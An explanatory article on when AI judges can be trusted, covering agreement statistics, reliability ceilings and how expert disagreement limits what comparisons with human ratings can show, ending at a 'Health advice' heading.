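# When AI judges can be trusted: expert agreement and the target of automatic evaluation

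## What an AI judge is and what its scores are compared with

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to score, rank or label the outputs of an AI system. Researchers often call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). It spread because much of what developers want to evaluate is open-ended. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but it can't mark summaries this way, because two good summaries of the same article may have hardly a sentence in common. People can grade such work, but this is slow and costs money, while a language model does it in seconds. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for the results: measuring how well a system performs, improving models during training, and producing labelled data.

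An AI judge is a measuring instrument, so it needs to be checked before anyone relies on it. The usual check compares its scores with those of people, ideally experts in the subject. If the experts agree on what a good answer is, the comparison shows whether the judge's scores match their shared view. If they disagree, the comparison still yields a number, but it is much less clear what the judge was supposed to match. Whether such a number can support trust in the judge is contested, and the answer depends a good deal on why the experts disagree.

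### Three formats

An AI judge's inputs vary little between studies, though the form of its verdict varies more. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes the usual inputs as the original question, the answer being evaluated, and either a reference answer (one known or assumed to be correct) or a rubric (written grading criteria).

In the simplest format, the judge scores one answer on a scale. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt instructing the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. A chatbot's travel post about Hawaii might get a 7.

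The judge can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One chatbot repeats itself about the money supply, while the other gives three separate examples. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, picks the second answer.

With a rubric, the judge checks an answer against criteria written in advance. For a question about chest pain, a criterion might read "tells the user to call emergency services", and the judge marks it as met or unmet. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), this kind of grading, with criteria from experts, is now used in health settings.

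Each format has drawbacks. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as systems are added, since ten systems make 45 pairs. Single scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the developer changes judge models. With a rubric, whoever writes the criteria decides much of what counts as good before the judging begins.

Any of these formats can include a reference answer, which can greatly reduce the judge's errors. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with two candidate answers shown in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved each problem independently and then saw its own solution as a reference, it did so in 3 of 20.

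### The usual validation procedure

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators normally check a judge. They have several people rate each output in a sample, then merge the ratings for each output into a single gold label, which they treat as correct. They often do this by majority vote or averaging. The judge rates the same outputs, and the evaluators report how often it agrees with the gold labels.

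*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, used the majority decision of three annotators as the human consensus. The annotators labelled a sample of 1,000 model responses using the same decision rubric as the AI judges. All three gave the same label in 88.3% of cases. In the other 11.7%, at least one annotator disagreed with the consensus label, but the label doesn't show this.

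Some evaluators compare the judge with each person separately instead of merging people's judgments first. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable dynamics between AI systems and their users, the judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with one another. Arguments for using judges rely heavily on claims like this.

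They need some care, because the two figures are not always of the same kind. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, the judge agreed with the human scores better than the annotators agreed among themselves. The likely reason, as the paper itself points out, is that the judge's scores met an average of three ratings, in which individual noise partly cancels, while the annotators' scores met each other raw. A judge can "beat" human agreement this way without being any better than a human rater. (Disagreement among raters also limits how much agreement any judge can show, which is a separate problem.)

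### The MT-Bench result

The human-level claim goes back to Zheng and colleagues. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes. The team called these people experts because most were graduate students and so more skilled than typical crowd workers, though this is a fairly loose use of the term.

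The paper defined agreement as the chance that two randomly picked raters, such as GPT-4 and one person, give the same verdict on a random question. This compares individual votes with each other, so the averaging problem does not arise. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper's summary, that agreement was above 80% and on a par with agreement between humans, became the standard justification for AI judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* was still citing it in October 2026.

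Those percentages leave out ties, which made up roughly a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. On second-turn answers, the figures were 66% and 67%. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better, so the average depends on how many pairs in the sample have a large gap in quality. When labellers who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its reasoning, they were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases.

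### Measuring agreement

Whether 66% or even 85% agreement is high depends on how often the raters would agree by chance. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Two people who answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins will agree about 50% of the time. If both say "yes" nearly every time, they will agree far more often, even without looking at the items.

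Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

When an expert and a judge each label the same 100 answers, kappa is 1 if they agree on every answer, 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

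| | Expert: acceptable | Expert: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 88 + 2 = 90 answers, so $p_o = 0.90$. Each calls 93% of the answers acceptable. By chance, they would both say "acceptable" on 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the items and both say "unacceptable" on 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, so $p_e = 0.87$. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. It is so low because, as the table shows, the judge rejected only two of the seven answers that the expert rejected, and the expert had accepted most of the answers that the judge rejected. If the answers had split evenly, with 45 agreed acceptances, 45 agreed rejections and the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

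Kappa can mislead in the other direction. When one label is rare, a few disagreements over the rare cases can reduce kappa to zero even though the raters agree on almost everything. This is known as the prevalence paradox. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents that overstep their permissions, the same judge model had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation and slightly below zero on two others, largely because those two hardly ever occurred. A low kappa on a lopsided sample may therefore mean that the judge is bad or that the sample had too few cases with the rare label. A lopsided sample does not always produce a low kappa. In *OmniToM* (2026), which tests how well models track what characters in a story believe, one model matched the human labels 97% of the time on a dimension where a single label dominates, and its kappa was still 0.77.

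Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The choice of statistic can considerably change how strong the agreement looks. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), judges reached up to 79% raw agreement with people, but kappa for the human–judge comparisons was between 0.34 and 0.44, and alpha, with credit for near misses, was between 0.49 and 0.60.

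For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. If real differences between answers contribute 6 units of variance, differences in the raters' strictness 2 and random error 2, the ICC is 6/10, or 0.6. Some versions leave out strictness, which gives a higher figure. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the sample. The same raters will get a lower ICC on answers of nearly equal quality, because real differences make up less of the variation.

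### What later work did to the MT-Bench figure

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, including models released as late as March 2026. Raw agreement with the human labels was between 79% and 85%, about the same as in 2023. Kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51, which is fair to moderate by most conventions.

Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. With three equally common verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie), a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes the items that people called ties, but their kappa apparently includes them. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from close calls, where one rater saw a tie and the other saw a winner. Zheng and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their 66% agreement with ties included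 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.49 if chance agreement is one third, which is close to what the better judges of 2026 achieve.

The same arithmetic converts the 63% agreement among people to about 0.44. On these figures GPT-4 matches the human level, but that level is not high. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found an alpha of 0.478 between people on the 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human ratings, far below the 0.8 that researchers commonly ask for. It found a somewhat lower alpha for GPT-4, 0.396, so even whether GPT-4 matches people depends on which comparisons and which statistic are used.

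Better models have barely changed this. Norman and colleagues measured a kappa on MT-Bench of 0.451 for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and 0.457 for GPT-5.4, from March 2026. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606. One plausible reading is that the newer model is a much better judge but MT-Bench cannot show the improvement, because the votes a judge is meant to match do not agree closely enough with each other.

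A result on chatbot answers does not carry over to other tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested models against 20 sets of human ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the human ratings, measured by kappa, averaged 0.28 on the categorical sets and ranged from −0.24 on the safety of conversations to 0.84 on instruction following.

### Reliability and validity

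Agreement figures are evidence about both reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result for the same item, and validity is whether it captures what its users take it to measure. Drawing on measurement theory in the social sciences, Chehbouni and colleagues attribute unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. Validity applies to a particular use of the scores, so a judge may be valid for catching factual errors but not for ranking prose style.

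A judge can be reliable and still be badly biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small model in Norman and colleagues' study, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, meaning that it gave almost exactly the same verdicts when asked again. But it also favoured answers in one position. When each pair was shown in both orders, it picked that position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would have picked it half the time. Repeating the test would not reveal this bias, because the model makes the same mistake on every run.

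Comparison with human ratings is supposed to supply the missing evidence. In measurement theory, this is a test of convergent validity, in which a new measure gains support if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. The test depends on the quality of the established measure, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human ratings of text are often inadequate because researchers define their criteria loosely or not at all. The judge and the human raters may also be scoring different qualities. SummEval, for example, is a widely used collection of summaries with human ratings for fluency and other qualities. Of three studies that used it to test judges, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another used its own definition.

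Disagreement with experts is just as hard to interpret. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), the judge closest to the experts had an average kappa of only 0.107 with them when comparing replies to the same hateful post, but 0.390 with other AI judges. The judges may all miss something the experts notice, or the experts may not have agreed on what makes a good reply, leaving little for any judge to match.

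### The argument from expert disagreement

That second possibility leads to a general argument about when a comparison with experts can validate a judge. The argument has three premises and a conclusion that follows from them.

1. *A score measures something only if there is a definite thing it should match.* Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a related point about evaluating generative AI, which they treat as a problem of social-science measurement. On the framework they use, a broad idea such as "helpfulness" has to become a precise concept before anyone can say whether an instrument captures it. A short answer may be more helpful to one reader and a thorough one to another, and a judge that scores "helpfulness" without settling such matters has no clear target. The main objection is that a score can be useful with no target of this kind, provided it predicts something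 people care about, such as which product users will keep.

2. *For open-ended work, only expert judgement fixes that thing.* No answer key exists for a legal memo or a reply to a grieving patient, and the people best placed to say what makes one good are those who know the field. Critics can answer that outcomes sometimes settle the matter without the experts, as when code passes its tests or a treatment works, and that experts can all be wrong together.

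3. *Where qualified experts lastingly disagree, their judgement fixes no single answer.* The word "lastingly" matters here. When the makers of SummEval had experts rate the summaries a second time, kappa among them rose from 0.41 to 0.71, so much of the first disagreement was of a kind that more work could remove. The premise concerns what is left after such work. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as part of what evaluators should study, and not merely as noise to clean away. Against this, one can hold that there is a right answer all along and that some of the experts have persistently missed it.

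4. *So a match with one merged label does not show, in such cases, that the judge measures quality.* Merging produces a gold label whether or not the experts agree: a vote of two to one gives the same label as a vote of three to none. Guerdan and colleagues use the term rating indeterminacy for the condition in which more than one rating of an item is reasonable, and they propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. Under the usual procedure, a judge that matches the merged label may have learned only to side with the larger camp. This does not make it a bad judge, but the match is no longer evidence that it is a good one. Defenders of merged labels reply that individual errors cancel when evaluators combine several ratings, so that the merged label may lie closer to an answer's true quality than any single expert's rating does.

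## How expert agreement limits what a comparison can show

How far experts' individual errors cancel in a merged label, and how closely any judge can match what is left, follow from a model of ratings that psychologists developed in the early twentieth century, now known as classical test theory. It treats every rating as the sum of two parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{true score} + \text{error}.$$

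The term "true score" is misleading. An answer's true score is the average rating it would get if every expert in the relevant pool rated it repeatedly, so it includes any mistake that all the experts share. A judge that reproduces the true scores exactly predicts expert opinion perfectly, but it assesses quality correctly only if the experts do.

### The limit for numerical ratings

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true scores (the ICC is one way of estimating it). Suppose that the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors, and that both are unrelated to the true scores. The errors then spread out each set of ratings without making the two sets vary together. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, so the errors enlarge the denominator and leave the numerator alone.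 With $\rho_J$ for the judge's reliability and $\rho_H$ for that of the human ratings, this gives

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_J\,\rho_H} \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho_J\,\rho_H},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that the judge and the experts would show if neither made random errors. It cannot be more than 1, which gives the limit on the right. Statisticians call the effect attenuation.

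If human ratings have a reliability of 0.27, even a perfect judge can correlate with them at no more than about 0.52 (√0.27). If the judge's own reliability is 0.8, the cap falls to about 0.46 (√(0.27 × 0.8)). *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this second form, which accounts for both reliabilities, for models that predict how authentic an image looks to people. It estimates the models' reliability from the agreement among ten variants.

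Reliabilities as low as 0.27 do occur. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimated 0.269 for a collection of speech clips that people had rated for quality, using half of the raters, or about nine ratings per clip. Cumlin reaches the limit by a slightly different route, defining a perfect predictor as one that gives each item its expected average rating. Its correlation with the averages that people actually gave is

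$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the expected averages}}{\text{variance of the observed averages}}}.$$

This version allows raters to disagree more about some items than about others, but it still requires their errors to be independent. If the estimate is right, its square should equal the correlation between two separate rounds of rating. Cumlin simulated two rounds by splitting the raters in each of four datasets in half. The predicted and actual correlations were 0.798 and 0.801 for one set of speech clips, and 0.734 and 0.728 for films. The fit was looser for the noisiest dataset, at 0.258 and 0.297.

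A program can score well below the ceiling even when unreliable ratings have lowered that ceiling. Cumlin found that DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts speech quality, had a correlation of 0.873 with human ratings on a full test set, where the ceiling was 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392, while the ceiling fell only to 0.701. Unreliable ratings therefore account for part of the drop, and the program accounts for much of the rest.

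The ceiling applies to the expected correlation, so an observed correlation can exceed it. This can happen by luck in a small sample. It can also happen if the judge's errors are related to those of the people it is compared with, for example because developers trained it on their ratings and it learned their quirks. The reliability estimate may also be uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which audits AI judges against workers' ratings grouped by occupation, estimated a human reliability of 0.093 and so a ceiling of about 0.30. The paper's interval for the underlying correlation, 0.010 to 0.087, would put the ceiling between 0.14 and 0.40. The paper describes the figure as dependent on assumptions, not as a universal ceiling.

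### What averaging does

Adding raters raises the ceiling. Take the variance of a single expert's ratings as 1 and let $r$ be their reliability, so that true scores contribute $r$ and errors contribute $1-r$. Averaging $k$ experts leaves the true-score part as it was and, if the errors are independent, divides the error part by $k$. The reliability of the average is then

$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

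This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The average correlation between pairs of experts can stand in for $r$, because two equally reliable experts whose only difference is random error should correlate at exactly $r$. The same reasoning gives a human benchmark. One further expert, compared with the average of $k$ others, should correlate with it at

$$\sqrt{r\,R_k}.$$

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) offers an unusually good check because 80 trained raters scored the same recordings of language learners. For fluency, the reliability was 0.371 for one rater and 0.979 for the average of all 80, as the formula predicts. A perfect model could therefore reach a correlation of 0.99 with the average. A single rater should reach 0.60, and the measured figure was 0.62. To test whether a model is as good as a trained rater,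 a developer should compare the model's correlation with the average to 0.60. The correlation between two single raters, about 0.39, would be too easy a target, and no single rater comes near 0.99.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also reports a ceiling based on the ICC and the typical correlation between one rater and the average of the rest. Many other studies report only the agreement between pairs of people.

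### Sixteen managers and an AI judge

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked language models for advice on business decisions. In one scenario, test users are becoming attached to a company's AI companion, and the company must choose between expanding rapidly, launching more slowly with limits and warnings, and moving into supervised medical use. To validate their AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had 16 practising managers rate the advice for ten scenarios. The managers and the judge scored the advice from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including how well it was justified and whether it respected the stated constraints.

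The judge's rank correlation with the average of the 16 managers was 0.715, while the mean rank correlation between pairs of managers was 0.158. Ozturk Birim and colleagues use the second figure as the benchmark and conclude that the judge agrees with the managers' collective opinion more closely than the managers agree with one another.

With $r = 0.158$, the formulas give the following.

| Experts in the average | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for a perfect judge | Expected correlation for one further expert |
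|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The average of the 16 managers has a reliability near 0.75, even though any two of them barely agree. One manager should correlate with the average of the other 15 at about 0.34, so a judge as good as a typical manager would score more than twice the benchmark of 0.158. A much worse judge would also pass, because reaching 0.158 against the average of 16 requires a correlation of only 0.18 with the managers' true scores, compared with 0.40 for a typical manager.

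Beating 0.158 is therefore a weak test, but the judge scored 0.715, about twice the 0.34 expected of a manager and over 80% of the ceiling. Under this model, it predicts the managers' shared ranking better than most managers would, so the paper's conclusion may well be correct, even though beating the paper's benchmark is little evidence for it.

These figures are approximate for several reasons. The formulas apply to ordinary linear correlations among equally reliable raters, but the study reports rank correlations. The managers' average scores on the four criteria were all between 4.45 and 4.66 out of 5, which leaves little variation to rank and many ties. Each rater's 40 scores come from only ten pieces of advice, so they are not independent, and pooling the criteria mixes differences between criteria with differences between answers. When the criteria are taken separately, the judge's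 correlation was 0.915 for justification and 0.530 for actionability, each based on ten scores. The justification figure is above the estimated ceiling of 0.87, but with so few scores this does not contradict the estimate, and the managers may also have been more reliable on that criterion.

Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a rater is. The judge's average score was 3.53 and the managers' was 4.58, and the judge came within one point of their average in only 57.5% of cases. The judge might be usable for ranking advice, but a company that used its raw scores to decide which advice was good enough would reject a lot of advice that managers would accept.

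### Why human agreement is not the ceiling

The choice of reference can decide whether a judge seems to beat people at all. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five AI judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On one rubric, which concerned whether an answer met the checkable requirements of the task, judges correlated with individual raters at 0.418, and the raters correlated with each other at 0.474. Against the average of all three raters, the judges' figure rose to 0.519. Nothing about the judges had changed, and the theory predicts the rise exactly:

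$$0.418\times\sqrt{\frac{3}{1+2\times 0.474}} = 0.519.$$

To compare like with like, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one rater and scored both that person and each judge against the average of the other two. Their results, which they give as angles, correspond to correlations of about 0.49 for the judges and 0.55 for the person. The judges' apparent lead was gone. (Formal tests of whether a judge can replace a human rater build on comparisons of this kind.)

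Even when every comparison is between individuals, a judge can agree with people more than people agree with each other. In the first row of the table above, two managers correlate at 0.16, but a perfect judge would correlate with a single manager at 0.40, because only the manager's ratings contain error.

Many researchers have described human agreement as an upper bound on what a machine can achieve. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in well-known journals, university lectures and textbook authors' slides, although an earlier review had identified 20 systems that exceeded this bound. They tested the claim by simulating two annotators who each sorted items into two classes with some randomness, then training a simple statistical model on their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at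 a kappa of only 0.16 on average, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35.

They then gave the two annotators different thresholds, so that one consistently labeled items positive more readily than the other. The model's advantage grew, because it learned a threshold between the two and so agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other. Human agreement exceeded the model's in some settings, mostly where the model lacked information that the annotators used. A judge that exceeds human agreement may therefore have learned the correct labels despite the annotators' random errors, or it may have learned a compromise between annotators who apply different standards.

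### The two-option case

Many evaluations ask which of two answers is better, and for these the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose that one answer really is better and that each expert picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, since with two options two wrong experts must choose the same answer. So

$$P(\text{two experts agree}) = p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

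A perfect judge always picks the better answer, so it agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, which happens with probability $p$. If $p$ is strictly between 0.5 and 1, the perfect judge agrees with an expert more often than the experts agree with each other.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, for example, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes research ideas, used an automated pipeline to turn the ideas into short research reports, and had GPT-5.5 judge which reports were better. To check the judge, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise and showed each of them one of ten pairs of reports, with five experts per pair. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, and the judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time.

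Setting $p^2+(1-p)^2 = 0.58$ gives $p = 0.70$. On this model the experts are right 70% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with them 70% of the time, which is close to the observed 68%. A judge that is right with probability $q$ agrees with an expert with probability $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which equals 0.68 when $q = 0.95$. Agreement of 68% may look mediocre, but it could come from a judge that is right 95% of the time.

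The judge's agreement with the expert majority is also consistent with 95% accuracy. If each expert is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. A judge that is right 95% of the time should then match the majority on about eight pairs in ten, and this judge matched it on exactly eight in ten.

However, ten pairs are very few, so the 95% interval for the judge's agreement with individual experts is wide, from 54% to 80%. The lower end corresponds to a judge that is right only 60% of the time, which is close to chance. The upper end is higher than even a perfect judge should reach. The interval also includes 58%, the rate at which experts agree with each other, so the study does not establish that the judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other.

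The model also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If some are easier than others, the same average agreement between experts puts a lower ceiling on how often a judge can agree with them. For example, if the experts are unanimous on 16% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two experts would again agree 58% of the time (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5). No judge could do better than 58% either, because any verdict on a split pair matches only half of the experts. Human agreement equals the ceiling only when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. For intermediate cases with 58% agreement, the ceiling lies between 58% and 70%.

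Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved a related bound for any number of options. If there are many annotators, each item has one correct label, and the annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy is at most roughly the square root of their agreement rate. For 58% agreement this gives 76%, which is looser than the two-option figure because it does not use the fact that, with two options, two wrong experts must agree. Xu and colleagues propose calling a model superhuman when its agreement with the merged human label is reliably above this bound. The judge's eight out of ten is above 76%, but with only ten pairs this is almost no evidence that the judge is superhuman. The method also assumes that when the merged label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as to repeat the mistake. A model that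 tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators would violate this assumption.

### The same figures without a right answer

All of this takes for granted that one report in each pair really is better. Suppose instead that experts hold one of two standards. Some of them care most about originality, say, and the others about careful experiments, and in each of the ten pairs one report is the more original and the other the more careful. Every expert applies their own standard without error. If 70% hold the first standard and 30% the second, two randomly chosen experts agree when they share a standard, which happens with probability

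$$0.7^2+0.3^2 = 0.58.$$

A judge that always applies the majority's standard agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. These numbers are the same as before, and the match goes beyond the averages.

| | Experts make random errors about one right answer | Experts apply two standards without error |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 58% | 58% |
| Best possible judge agrees with one expert | 70% | 70% |
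| That judge matches a majority of five | 84% | 84% |
| An expert who judges the same pair again repeats the verdict | 58% | 100% |

The first three rows use one verdict from each expert, and no statistic based on those verdicts can distinguish the two models, because both predict the same distribution of votes on every pair. Yet the models lead to opposite conclusions about the judge. If the experts make random errors, the judge is close to perfect and more accurate than the experts checking it. If the experts apply two standards, the judge applies the standard of the larger group, and the other 30% of experts would reject its verdict every time, with good reason.

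Random error and differing standards would produce different patterns if each expert judged several pairs. If errors are random, an expert who dissents on one pair is no more likely than anyone else to dissent on the next, whereas the same people would dissent each time if the experts held two different standards. The report comparison can't test this because each of its 50 participants judged only one pair. Repeating the same question would not be quite enough, because a person can make the same mistake twice. It would be more informative to see whether the same people side together across different items, and for what reasons.

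Adding raters also helps more when experts make random errors than when they hold two standards. If experts make random errors and are right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 15 about 95% of the time, so more verdicts bring the gold label closer to the truth. If they hold two standards, a larger panel makes the label equally stable, but it only establishes more firmly which standard is more common, and the disagreement stays at 30%. The Spearman–Brown formula would correctly assign a high reliability to the average of a large divided panel, since another large panel from the same pool would produce nearly the same average. But that average might be a compromise that hardly any of the experts would endorse.

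Disagreement among annotators is often a mixture of noise and real differences in judgment. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from another, where disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and noise alone could not explain it. Statistical methods can help separate the two if the data include several ratings from each person. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that estimates separate correct labels for different groups of annotators while discounting careless ones. In simulations, it recovered the labels of both the majority and the minority. The paper also warns that traditional models, which assume one right answer, can lead researchers to mistake good annotators who disagree systematically for poor ones. Removing these annotators would raise the measured agreement, and with it the judge's score, by deleting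 the minority's view.

The managers' ratings are more informative than the report comparison on this point, because all 16 managers rated the same advice. The mean correlation between two managers was 0.158, but the highest for any pair was 0.88. If all the managers shared one view and differed only by equal amounts of random error, a correlation that high would be somewhat surprising, even among 120 pairs. Some managers may have applied a common standard that others did not share. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only ten pieces of advice and the scores were bunched near the top of the scale. If the managers did apply different standards, the reliability of 0.75 measures how stable the panel's average is, not how close it comes to a single correct assessment of the advice.

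## How judges perform where experts agree and where they do not

Noise in a panel's ratings lowers the score of any judge compared with them, whatever the average rating represents. Studies should therefore report better results on tasks where experts agree, even if judges are equally good at every task. Judges may also come closer to the experts' shared view on those tasks even after allowing for the noise, but the evidence for this is mixed. Judges do well on several tasks where experts agree, but fail on others where experts agree fairly well, most clearly when the judge lacks knowledge of the subject.

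### Two tasks with high agreement

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, built a benchmark of 118 problems in which language models look for formulas that explain scientific data. Ordinary code can measure how well a formula predicts new data, but a formula may predict well and still make no scientific sense. On one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. The team therefore used AI judges for three further scores:

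- *validity*, or whether a formula respects the scientific constraints of the problem
- *structure*, or how much it recovers of a hidden formula that generated the data
- *memorization*, or whether a formula that a model wrote without seeing any data matches the published one.

Five researchers with scientific training labelled 135 items for each score without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judges' kappa against the researchers' majority label was 0.82 for validity, 0.84 for structure and 0.77 for memorization. All three fell within the range of kappas between pairs of researchers.

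As in the study of 16 managers, agreement between pairs of people is a lenient standard for a judge that is compared with a merged label. Suppose that two researchers agree at a kappa of 0.80 on a balanced yes-or-no question and make only random errors. Each is then right about 95% of the time, a majority of five is almost always right, and one more researcher would agree with that majority at a kappa of about 0.89. A judge that agrees with the majority at a kappa of 0.77 would be right about 89% of the time. Its kappa could fall within the range for pairs of researchers even though it makes about twice as many mistakes as a typical researcher.

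*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing each judge with each person separately. The task was to score a question-answering system's answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 by checking it against a reference answer. Three trained professionals rated 1,994 answers, and the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.801. The team then ran 54 language models on the same task.

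They classed 23 of the models as human-like and four as more consistent than people. The human-like models had kappas between 0.753 and 0.806, so some were well below the human average of 0.801, which only five of the 54 models exceeded. The human-like class is a rough measure because the team based it on the spread among only three pairs of people. GPT-4o, at 0.728, and GPT-5-chat, at 0.720, fell below the human-like range. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, reached 0.811. The weakest judge, a very small Llama model, had a kappa of 0.005.

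So high agreement among people makes a high score possible for a judge but does not guarantee one. The choice of model still matters a great deal, and a newer or more famous model is not always better.

The good results are also hard to interpret because in both studies the people and the judges worked from the same reference answer or checklist. To assess validity, for example, Huang and colleagues broke the question into specific requirements, such as that a quantity must never be negative, and the judge could run code to test them. A checklist like this probably helps people agree and helps the judge succeed. If so, the two would go together because both depend on how well the task is specified, and agreement itself might add little.

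### Four criteria for the same summaries

Comparing criteria within a dataset removes some of these differences between tasks. In SummEval, three experts rated the same 1,700 summaries for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated how much the experts agreed and had three open models rate the summaries on the experts' five-point scale.

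| Criterion | Alpha between experts | Agreement between judges and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.798 | up to 0.726 |
| Fluency | 0.588 | low, in some cases negative |
| Relevance | 0.398 | below 0.726 for every judge |

The judges' best result was on consistency, where the experts also agreed most among these three criteria, as the claim predicts. This makes sense because a rater can check consistency line by line, comparing the summary's statements with the article. Relevance depends on which points in the article count as the main ones, and careful readers may choose different points.

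Fluency does not fit this pattern. Experts agreed on it more than on relevance, and a judge that matched their shared view exactly could have reached about 0.77 (√0.588). The judges fell so far short of this that noise in the experts' ratings can't explain the gap, so the problem must be mostly with the judges. Their fluency ratings also agreed very little from run to run when Haldar and Hockenmaier repeated the same prompt, which suggests that they weren't applying any stable standard of fluency.

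SummEval also has ratings from crowd workers, who agreed with one another moderately on every criterion, with alphas between 0.48 and 0.51. But their agreement with the experts was never above 0.247. If both groups had been rating the same quality with random error, their agreement on consistency should have been about 0.62 (√(0.798 × 0.48)). The two groups must have differed systematically, in strictness or in what they took "consistency" to mean. A judge that matched one group closely would therefore have scored poorly against the other.

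### Health advice

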